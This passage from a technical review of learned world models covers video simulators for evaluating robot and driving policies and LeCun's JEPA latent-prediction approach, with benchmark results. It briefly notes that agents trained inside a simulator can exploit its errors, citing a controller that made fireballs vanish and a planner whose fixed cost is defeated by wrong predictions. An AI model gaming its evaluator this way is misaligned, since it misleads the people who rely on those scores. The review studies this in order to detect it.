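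The theorem doesn't show that a video model with low prediction error on ordinary driving records has learned what the brake does, because low error on those records isn't evidence that the model can adapt to many interventions. It also doesn't show which data or training methods would produce a causal model.

### Comparisons with real robots

The most varied comparison comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 to predict the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras, given a starting picture and a list of future arm positions. They ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions were misspelt or in Spanish. People scored the eight-second videos, and the researchers ran the same policies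 on real robots from the same starting points. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Noisy policies were overestimated instead, while Quevedo and colleagues found a similar underestimate for the familiar policy. Because good policies succeed more often than they fail, errors in the generated video can turn more successes into failures than the reverse. The real rates are also uncertain. With 80 attempts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of almost six points, so even tests on real robots can't reliably rank two policies that are five points apart.

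Choromanski and colleagues also used an image generator to edit the starting pictures. They changed the background, added a small or large soft toy, or replaced the object the robot had to handle, and then recreated the edited scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object would hurt performance the most and the toys the least. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, though with so few conditions this correlation isn't statistically significant. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, it went for a banana.

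The same method can find dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The real robot did the same when both scenes were restaged with props. Such a finding is useful even if the simulator's predicted success rates are wrong, because a real test can confirm it. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the simulator still has trouble simulating contact and small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

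Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) used much smaller models in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. They trained one for each task on about 600 episodes of "play", which took one person around six hours to record. They then ran four types of policy, at several stages of training, from 20 starting positions per task. The correlation between scores in the model and on the real robot ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 on the four tasks, which included pushing a T-shaped block and threading a rope through clips. Scores in the model were slightly too high on three of the tasks. Play probably contains more fumbles than expert demonstrations do, which may have kept the scores from being further off. However, the starting positions came from the model's training distribution, so the test didn't cover scenes unlike the training data.

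In a second experiment, people steered the robot inside the model, and policies learned from these virtual demonstrations. Diffusion Policy scored 87.9% after learning only from virtual demonstrations and 90.3% after learning only from real ones, while ACT scored 76.2% and 73.6%. The gap was larger for a third policy, π0.5, which scored 73.1% with virtual demonstrations and 88.8% with real ones, although Wang and colleagues call the two kinds of data comparable.

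*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports the highest agreement with real robots. It compares 4,188 generated rollouts of eight general-purpose policies with results from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The correlation was 0.989. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.970, about what you would get if one pair of neighbouring policies were swapped.

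### What makes a simulator agree with the robot

Ma and colleagues studied which properties of a world model are associated with reliable evaluation. Their benchmark, WMBench, contains 2,989 recorded trajectories from eight real tasks. About half of the trajectories come from policies that sometimes failed. More than 100 teams submitted generated rollouts through a public challenge. Annotators gave each complete episode 3 points for the right outcome in a good video, 2 for the right outcome in a flawed video, 1 for the wrong outcome in a good video, and 0 for the wrong outcome in a bad video.

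The models' scores correlated at 0.88 with how stable objects looked over time, but at −0.45 with how stable the background looked. A video where nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but is useless for testing a policy. The correlation with overall visual quality was 0.78, which is less informative than it seems because annotators already gave points for good-looking videos.

How actions enter the model also mattered. Ma and colleagues measured how closely the generated arm followed its correct path, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any action input, a small version of Wan scored 0.158. Supplying the actions through attention raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing the planned arm positions as an image aligned with the camera view, and feeding it in alongside the video, raised it to 0.353.

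They built their own simulator, GigaWorld-1, along these lines and ran policies in it on four tasks, such as folding a box and pouring fries. Its predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those of three models from the challenge, which often overestimated success. The paper's headline gain of 14.9% is an improvement over Wan 2.2 in the average of six video measures, and doesn't measure how closely the simulator's policy results match real ones.

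In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether world models improve policies, the top level of the eight-level ladder. They train policies by reinforcement learning inside a world model, then test them in a conventional simulator. The policies improved in the simulator, but the paper reports "severe reality gaps" on real robots, especially in tasks with long contact.

They also had world models predict the signals of touch sensors and used the predictions to control a simulated robot. By one measure of similarity, Genie Envisioner predicted touch better than Vidar did (0.456 against 0.278). But the robot plugged in an HDMI cable in 70% of attempts with Vidar, none with Genie Envisioner, and all with Wan 2.2. With each of the three models, it failed every attempt to lift a bottle, while a simpler policy without a world model succeeded 80% of the time. A single success rate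 for a simulator can therefore hide large differences between tasks.

### Whether the arm and the objects obey the actions

Success rates don't reveal where a simulator goes wrong. Co, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSimProbe*, check separately whether the arm moves as commanded and whether objects respond only to what the arm does. They trained six open world models on data from three conventional robot simulators. The same simulators then supplied the correct result for more than 18,000 test cases, including actions that no sensible policy would take. There are five sets of tests:

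- Small changes. Testers alter one component of an action by a small and a larger amount, and compare the ratio of the two effects in the model with the true ratio.
- Actions from another task. All six models became less accurate as these actions departed further from the usual ones for the scene.
- Actions from different people and policies. The models reproduced the movements of well-trained policies better than those of half-trained ones, by 10.8 to 16.1 points out of 100.
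- Near contact. Nothing touches the object, so it should stay still.
- Kinds of contact. A VLM identifies whether the video shows the correct one of eight interactions. The models managed a tap in 41% to 57% of cases and shaking almost never.

The near-contact tests show the same optimism as the tests with noisy policies. The models scored 75.0 when the scene contained an extra object that the arm had no reason to touch, but only 38.6 when the scene looked like a real contact and the command that would cause it was missing. In a block-stacking task, Co and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an action beyond which the attempt always fails. It was 0.05 in the physics simulator, 0.374 in the world model LingBot-VA, and 1.78 in Cosmos-3-Nano, about 36 times the simulator's value. A policy could therefore stack the block in these models with far less precision than the task requires.

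VLM judges may miss cases where the simulated arm doesn't follow its commands. On rollouts with unusual actions, a VLM labelled the arm as following its commands in 91.7% of cases, while people did so in 42.2%.

These faults also affect policies that learn from generated data. Three policies, each trained on data from a different world model, succeeded in 78% to 86% of attempts on ordinary trajectories. On unusual ones, they succeeded in 53%, 34% and 21% of attempts, with higher success rates for policies trained on data from more accurate world models. This experiment covered only one task.

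*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulator trained on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. It beat five open models on four of these five test sets but trailed on small changes. Policies' success rates in the simulator had a correlation of 0.99 with their success rates in LIBERO, but LIBERO is itself a simulator, so this is weak evidence about real robots.

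Reka's *WorldModelGym* reverses the usual arrangement. A fixed policy acts in the real environment but sees only the frames that the world model predicts. If its average score is R₁ with real frames and R₂ with predicted ones, the result is

return retention = R₂/R₁

A policy that scores 900 normally and 630 with predicted frames has a retention of 0.7. The model receives the real frames again at fixed intervals, because in an environment with chance events even a perfect model's predictions would gradually diverge from what happened. The benchmark covers 125 tasks, mostly Atari games and simulated robots. Reka points out that the test only works with a competent policy, since one that acts at random scores the same whatever frames it receives. The method measures whether a model's errors affect a policy's performance. It needs the real environment at every step, so it can't replace real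 tests.

Models that take commands in words have similar problems. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) finds that current world models have trouble carrying out commanded actions, particularly when the command concerns the environment.

### Driving

Driving companies have a stronger reason to simulate, because they can't stage dangerous situations on public roads. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) presents Waymo's own model, which is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates both camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses). Waymo describes using it to simulate events that its cars almost never meet, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The model can also replay a recorded drive with different actions, for example to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

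The second use depends directly on the model responding correctly to actions, so the braking problem would do harm there. Waymo's announcement supports its claims of realism with example videos, but doesn't report how often the model's outcomes match real ones or whether the model ranks versions of the driving software correctly. Waymo may have these figures internally, but outsiders can't judge the simulator from the videos.

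*WorldLens* (2025), a public benchmark, grades driving world models on image quality, three-dimensional consistency, response to actions, usefulness for other driving software and human preference. No model led on all five. Models with convincing textures often broke physical rules, and those with stable geometry behaved less faithfully.

A hybrid design avoids part of the problem. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes OmniDreams, which generates only what the car's sensors would show, while a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, controls the traffic and physics. An obstacle then can't appear when the car brakes unless AlpaSim puts one there, although AlpaSim's simulated drivers may still behave unrealistically.

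### Policies that the simulator hasn't met

Developers want to use a simulator to evaluate new policies, but they can measure its agreement with real-world results only on policies they have already tested. The same survey warns that a simulator tuned on those earlier policies may misrank a new one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

A simulator can rank several policies perfectly and still misrank the next one, with no sign of the problem in the earlier results. Suppose we add a fifth policy, E, to the four in simulator X. E's real success rate is 10%, but its failures are near misses, and the simulator gives it a success rate of 50%. E now ranks first in the simulator. The correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.07, the MMRV rises from 0 to 0.48, and only 6 of 10 pairs are in the right order.

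The studies with the highest agreement give little information about such cases. The eight policies in the Veo study were versions of one design, and the four types in the study by Wang and colleagues all learned by imitating people. The comparison with RoboArena used a wider set of policies, but all eight were general-purpose models. A policy trained inside the simulator is a harder case, because it may exploit the simulator's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did.

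Testers can check for this weakness with little effort by including a deliberately damaged policy in every comparison, as Quevedo and colleagues did with noise, or by replaying the recorded actions of real failures in the simulator. If the simulator turns 45% of failures into successes, replaying just ten would almost certainly reveal the fault, because the chance that all ten still fail is about 0.3%. The recordings have to include failures like those of the new policy, though, and collecting them requires some runs of that policy on the real robot.

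## LeCun's proposal to predict representations and plan with them

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent that predicts a latent representation of what would follow from a sequence of actions, and searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome. It does not generate future frames, as a video model must before anyone can act on its prediction. The paper states a position and claims no priority for its ideas. LeCun writes that other researchers had already put forward almost all of them, and his contribution is a way of combining them.

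### The six modules

- Perception turns sensor data into a latent representation of the present state.
- The world model predicts the representations that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions. It also fills in facts that the sensors miss.
- The cost module gives each state a number, which is higher for worse states.
- The actor proposes action sequences and improves them.
- Short-term memory stores states together with their costs.
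- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task, for example by making perception extract the facts that matter for it.

The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The designer hard-codes the intrinsic cost (IC), which for a robot might rise with damage or a low battery. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also gives wasted energy as an example. The trainable critic (TC) learns from the stored states to predict later intrinsic costs.

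LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. This protection is limited because a planning agent applies the cost to predicted states. If the world model wrongly predicts a harmless outcome, the predicted cost will be low. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited this kind of error when it made fireballs vanish inside its model.

To plan, the agent runs the model forward through a proposed sequence of actions and adds up the costs of the predicted states:

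F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

It then changes the actions to lower F. All the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to any action would alter F. It carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have long used this procedure, called model-predictive control, but usually with a model and a cost function they wrote by hand. In LeCun's design, the agent learns the model and part of the cost function.

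Planning takes a lot of computation, so LeCun also lets the agent train a fast policy to imitate the plans it has found. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller was a fast policy from the start and never searched for a plan while playing.

### The argument against predicting pixels

Dawid and LeCun (2023) give the reasons for working with representations in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. A model that must give a single answer learns to predict the average of the possible futures, which in a video is a blur. A language model avoids this by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but a video model can't do the same for every possible frame because there are too many to list. Most decisions also depend on only a few details in a frame.

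LeCun gives an example similar to the ball and the wedge, in which one picture shows a car approaching a fork in the road and a later one shows it on one of the branches. The first picture doesn't show which way the driver will turn, so LeCun adds a latent variable z to represent the direction. Here z needs only two values, and the model can make a separate prediction for each.

A JEPA can also leave details out of the representation. In a video of the ball, the encoder could discard the grain of the wood and the flicker of a lamp, so the predictor would not have to predict them.

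The argument about blur is much weaker now because diffusion models sample one sharp future at a time. A JEPA that makes a single prediction has a similar problem, since the average of the latent vectors for "left" and "right" may describe neither exit. The argument about wasted effort still holds, because a video model has to use some of its capacity to predict the grain of the wood.

### How a JEPA learns, and how it can collapse

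Let x be the present frame and y a later one. The encoder turns them into latent vectors, and the predictor estimates the later vector from the earlier one, the action a and, in LeCun's full design, z:

s_x = Enc(x), s_y = Enc(y)

prediction error = distance between s_y and Pred(s_x, a, z)

If training lowers only this error, it can reach a useless solution called collapse. The encoder maps every frame to the same vector and the predictor always outputs that vector, so the error is zero. A model that predicts pixels can't reach zero error this way, because its targets are the actual frames, which training doesn't change.

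Dawid and LeCun therefore add terms to the loss that keep as much information as possible in s_x and s_y and as little as possible in z. Without a limit on z, the model could encode the whole answer in z and ignore the present frame.

Contrastive methods prevent collapse by also training on mismatched pairs of frames and requiring a large error for them. Dawid and LeCun argue against these methods because the number of mismatched pairs needed can grow exponentially with the size of the representation. They prefer to constrain the latent vectors directly. VICReg, for example, penalises any component whose standard deviation across a batch of frames falls below 1, and any two components that vary together.

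Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, simplified this approach. Their model, LeWM, has a loss with two terms:

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here z_{t+1} is the latent vector of the next frame, ẑ_{t+1} is its predicted value, Z is a batch of latent vectors, and λ is 0.1. SIGReg projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how much the values along each direction differ from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder maps every frame to the same point, so it receives a large penalty. An earlier JEPA called PLDM needed seven loss terms and six adjustable weights.

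DINO-WM, another JEPA, avoids collapse by using an image encoder that was trained beforehand and never changes.

Keeping the latent vectors spread out doesn't ensure that they encode useful information. Suppose the latent is a single number with a variance of 1, and that on the shaking board the random jolts account for half of the variance in where the ball reaches the wedge. If the number tracks the ball, its mean squared prediction error will be about 0.5. If it tracks the brightness of the room, which differs between recordings but stays constant during each, the error will be zero. Training would therefore produce a latent that encodes brightness, which has no bearing on where the ball goes. LeWM's latent has 192 numbers, so it can encode both, but training still favours whatever is easiest to predict.

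### One planning cycle

LeWM plans towards a picture of the goal, such as a block in its target position:

1. Encode the present frame and the goal picture.
2. Draw 300 random action sequences, each five prediction steps long. One prediction step covers five time steps of the environment.
3. Predict the latent vector at the end of each sequence.
4. Score each sequence by the squared distance between that vector and the encoded goal.
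5. Keep the 30 best, and draw the next 300 from a distribution fitted to them.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, up to 30 times in all.
7. Carry out the resulting plan, look at the new frame and start again.

Many planners carry out only the first action before replanning, but LeWM carries out all five steps. With 30 rounds, one plan takes 45,000 predictions, which LeWM finishes in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Its vectors are small, and it never renders a frame. The model has about 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours.

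Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In Reacher, it moves a two-jointed arm, in Two-Room it steers a dot through a door, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube. Huo, Song and Luo (2026), in *Flow-JEPA*, list the success rates:

| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% |
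| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| LeWM | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |

LeWM performs worst relative to the other methods on the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suspect SIGReg is the cause, because a dot in two rooms has too few independent properties to fill the latent's 192 dimensions. Yet a linear probe could recover the dot's position from the latent almost perfectly, so the failures don't come from a lack of position information in the latent.

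The plans are short. In at least three of the tasks, the goal was a recorded frame from only 25 time steps after the start. Over longer plans, the model's errors would have more steps to accumulate. For longer plans, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of JEPAs in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he gave the example of a trip from New York to Paris. The top level plans to reach the airport, the next level plans to get a taxi, and lower levels handle the walk to the street. LeWM has no such hierarchy, and Maes and colleagues list it as future work.

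### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

The best-known test on real robots is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each video and having the model predict the representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and used about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train a predictor that takes actions as input.

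The team used this model to control arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Like LeWM, it planned towards goal pictures, but it carried out one action at a time. The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. It picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 65%, but for these tasks the team also supplied pictures of intermediate stages, so the model didn't have to plan the order of the steps. Each figure comes from about 20 attempts, which leaves an uncertainty of around ten percentage points.

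Choosing an action took 16 seconds with the model that predicts representations and four minutes with NVIDIA's video model Cosmos. With Cosmos, the robot arm never completed a pick-and-place task. This is good evidence that planning with representations takes less computation, but weaker evidence that the predictions are better, because the planner tried only 80 action sequences per round with Cosmos, compared with 800 with the other model.

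V-JEPA 2 was also sensitive to the position of the camera. The model was not given the camera's position, so it had to infer from the picture which way the arm would move. The team tried several positions by hand and kept the one that worked best. Moving the camera does not change the cup or the arm, so a model that is consistent under perturbation would have worked from all of the positions.

### Measuring surprise

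A JEPA produces no video to grade, but a tester can show it a video and measure how wrong its predictions are:

surprise = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

The usual test pairs a video of a possible event with a video of an impossible one. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in one video but never comes out in the other. The model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, and random guessing would score 50%. Psychologists test babies in a similar way, by timing how long they stare at each event.

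*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested the first V-JEPA in this way. V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark but only 62% on InfLevel. A pixel-prediction model and several language models that accept video scored close to chance. LeCun cites the study in his lecture as a sign that V-JEPA has learned "some level of common sense".

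*IntPhys 2* (2025), by some of the same researchers, tested models on more complex scenes. Most of the models scored about 50%, while people were nearly always right. The high score on the original benchmark didn't carry over to these scenes.

In three of their environments, Maes and colleagues suddenly moved an object to a random place or changed its colour. LeWM's surprise rose significantly in all three after the move, but the rise after the colour change was smaller and not statistically significant. LeWM therefore seems to react more to position than to appearance. But surprise would also rise after a jump in a model that always predicted no change, so the test needs such a model as a baseline.

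Detecting an impossible event is easier than predicting the correct outcome, because the model only has to register a large error once the outcome is observed. Suppose a model ignores the ball's offset and always predicts that the ball will end up midway between two exits, each 10 centimetres from the middle. Its squared error is 100 square centimetres whichever exit the ball takes. If the ball instead jumps to a spot 40 centimetres from the middle, the error is 1,600. The error therefore distinguishes the impossible jump from a normal exit every time, even though the model can't predict which exit is correct.

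A harder version would pair a video of a ball at m = +1 leaving on the right with an edited video of the same ball leaving on the left. Both outcomes look ordinary, so only a model that uses the offset would have a higher prediction error on the second video.

### When only the picture changes

LeCun argues that a JEPA can ignore irrelevant detail. Several groups tested in 2026 whether it does.

An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, start with a recorded history and a visually altered copy, for example a blurred one. They run the model forward from both with the same actions and measure how far apart the predictions are:

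ACPC = √[(1/H) Σ ‖ẑ_k − z̃_k‖²]

Here ẑ_k is the latent vector predicted from the original after k actions, z̃_k is the one predicted from the altered copy, and H is usually 8. A low value means the alteration made little difference.

An and colleagues prove that altering the picture can't change the model's prediction error by more than this distance. They derive similar limits for planning. If one plan is predicted to end 2.0 units from the goal and another 2.2, an alteration that moves each endpoint by less than 0.1 can't reverse their ranking.

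A collapsed model would get a perfect score of zero, because all its predictions are identical. The study therefore uses two summary measures:

- The invariance radius is a high value of ACPC, the 90th percentile across many histories, relative to how far the latent normally moves in one step. Lower is better.
- The separation rate is the share of pairs of different states whose predicted paths stay further apart than this radius plus a small margin. Higher is better.

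Together, the two measures cover both halves of consistency under perturbation. On LeWM, they helped identify trained versions that still planned well when the image changed, and PLDM showed a similar pattern. Neither measure tests whether predictions are correct, so a model that reliably swapped left and right could do well on both.

Huo and colleagues tested planning directly by adding a patch of random noise to the background, away from the agent and the objects, while leaving the physics unchanged. LeWM's average success rate fell from 86% to 67%. On Push-T it fell from 96% to 58%, even with a smaller patch, which they used because the usual one reduced LeWM to near-random performance. LeWM's plans were evidently vulnerable to visual changes, even though it had reacted only weakly to changes of colour in the surprise test.

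Huo and colleagues blame the predictor, which trains only on the latent vectors of clean recordings, so a noisy starting frame has the same effect as an early error in a rollout. Their own model, Flow-JEPA, learns from many imperfect vectors because it starts from random latent vectors for all five future steps and moves them together towards a likely trajectory, much as a diffusion model turns noise into an image.

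| Task | LeWM, clean | LeWM, noisy | Flow-JEPA, clean | Flow-JEPA, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87% | 76% | 100% | 96% |
| Reacher | 86% | 74% | 90% | 90% |
| Push-T | 96% | 58% | 96% | 90% |
| Cube | 74% | 58% | 82% | 66% |

The Push-T result supports their diagnosis. Flow-JEPA's encoder for that task came from a model with a LeWM-style predictor and stayed frozen, so the improvement must come mostly from the new predictor. Each figure is based on 50 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little. The researchers also chose some of Flow-JEPA's settings separately for each task, which may inflate its scores.

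### Separating what the agent controls

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) aims to remove distractions from the representation itself. It divides LeWM's 192 numbers into 128 for things the agent controls and 64 for everything else. A small network learns to predict the agent's action from two successive values of the controllable part, which forces that part to record what the action did. A second network learns to predict the action from the other part, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. The planner uses only the controllable part.

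The team trained and tested models on scenes in which two coloured rectangles moved along the edges of the picture without blocking the view of the task. They also retrained LeWM on these scenes.

| Task | LeWM, clean | LeWM, rectangles | CF-JEPA, clean | CF-JEPA, rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86% | 7% | 61% | 48% |
| Push-T | 96% | 1% | 78% | 87% |
| Cube | 74% | 42% | 81% | 85% |
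| Two-Room | 87% | 33% | 95% | 95% |

LeWM's representation partly collapsed on Reacher. The number of directions in which its latent vectors varied substantially fell from about 48 to 2, and a decoder trained to reconstruct images from them left out the arm completely.

CF-JEPA avoids the worst of this, but it scores 25 points below LeWM on clean Reacher and 18 points below it on clean Push-T. The division into two parts also contributes less than it appears to from the table. With rectangles, a rival model that infers actions from the whole latent scored 86% on Push-T, 84% on Cube and 98% on Two-Room. CF-JEPA was clearly better only on Reacher, and on Push-T and Two-Room with many more rectangles.

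Byrd and colleagues also found a flaw in Cube as a test of vision. The actions directly specify where the robot's hand should go, so the planner needs only the goal picture. Success stayed the same when they hid the whole scene or pointed the camera away from the robot. High scores on Cube therefore aren't evidence that a model can recognize from images what the robot is doing.

The method assumes that things the agent can't control never affect its task. The task of placing the cup under the exit breaks this assumption. A robot controls the cup but not the ball, so training would tend to put the ball's offset in the part that the planner doesn't use. The planner would then have the cup's exact position but no information about where the cup should go. Byrd and colleagues give the similar example of a person working beside a robot.

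### Small objects that the representation leaves out

The opposite fault is to ignore something that matters. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks called SLIM, in which a small disc has to reach a coloured zone or push one of several small objects into it. LeWM solved 98% of Push-T trials in their tests but only 3 of 1,200 SLIM trials. A hand-written controller with access to the true state solved 82%.

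In SLIM, probes couldn't detect the disc or the objects in LeWM's latent, and its rollouts were no better than repeating the current latent vector. The disc rarely hits anything, and random actions move the objects at most 1/24 as far as the large block in Push-T, which moves whenever the agent touches it. An encoder can leave out the disc and the objects and still have a low prediction error. SIGReg doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the latent vectors to vary.

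When Strohm and colleagues changed the simulation so that actions affected more of the picture, the unmodified LeWM's success rate rose from 0.5% to 53%. Doubling the objects' radius didn't help, so their size wasn't the cause of the low success rate.

Training the encoder so that a small network could work out the action from successive latent vectors, as in CF-JEPA, raised average success on SLIM to 35%. The gain disappeared when the network was trained on shuffled actions, which shows that the information about actions was responsible. The model solved 99% of the tasks that only required moving the disc, 24% and 16% of two kinds of pushing task, and none of the hardest kind. A policy that ignores the goal and always moves in one well-chosen direction solves 20% of the first kind of pushing task.

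### The dispute with generative modelling

LeCun's position has hardened since 2022, when he described the world model as "a kind of 'simulator' of the relevant aspects of world". In his 2026 lecture, he said that world models should predict the results of actions in an abstract representation space, and should not be world simulators, digital twins, generative models or video generation systems. He advised other researchers to abandon generative models, and said that generative prediction "does not work" for images and video. He has a commercial interest in the question because his company, AMI Labs, builds planning systems around the kind of world model he recommends.

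Taken literally, the claim about video is wrong. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside a video model, and Google DeepMind's Veo simulator ranked eight robot policies accurately. The lecture's examples of blurry prediction cite papers from 2016. Flow-JEPA combines elements of both approaches, since it generates samples from noise but does so in latent space.

LeCun also calls world models that take actions as input "causal models of the environment", but taking actions as input isn't enough to make a model causal. A JEPA trained on the recordings of the operator and the cup would learn that the ball follows the cup, just as a video model would.

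Builders of generative simulators can answer that many uses require images. The policies that Google DeepMind tests in its Veo simulator take camera images as input, and so does Waymo's driving software, so neither could use a latent vector from someone else's encoder. Wang and colleagues also list as an advantage of video models that people can inspect the videos directly. People could see from the Veo videos why a policy had failed, which they couldn't have learned from a distance between latent vectors.

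One can train a decoder to turn a JEPA's latent vectors into images, as Maes and colleagues did. Their images showed the general scene but lost details such as the angle of the robot's hand. In a separate test, a probe's estimates of that angle from LeWM's latent vectors had a correlation of only 0.21 with the true angle, compared with 0.92 for DINO-WM. Losing the angle matters little if the robot is pushing a large block, but it could determine whether a grasp succeeds.

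Few world models of any kind let a user query the state of an object, such as a ball's position, while the model runs. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 papers presenting such models offered a way to query object states or physical properties during a run.

Leaving out detail helps if the detail doesn't affect the outcome, but the encoder has to select details before the task is known. In LeCun's full design, the configurator would control which details the perception module keeps. LeWM has no configurator, so its training data and loss permanently determine which details its encoder keeps. SLIM shows that an encoder can lose details like the ball's offset, which barely affects the next frame.

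FlipTest needs a video to score, so it can't test a JEPA, but a tester could adapt it. The tester would encode one picture of the ball at the left exit and one at the right, run the model from m = −1 and from m = +1, and check which encoded picture each prediction is closer to. A model that gives a single prediction and whose encoder has lost the offset would fail every pair.
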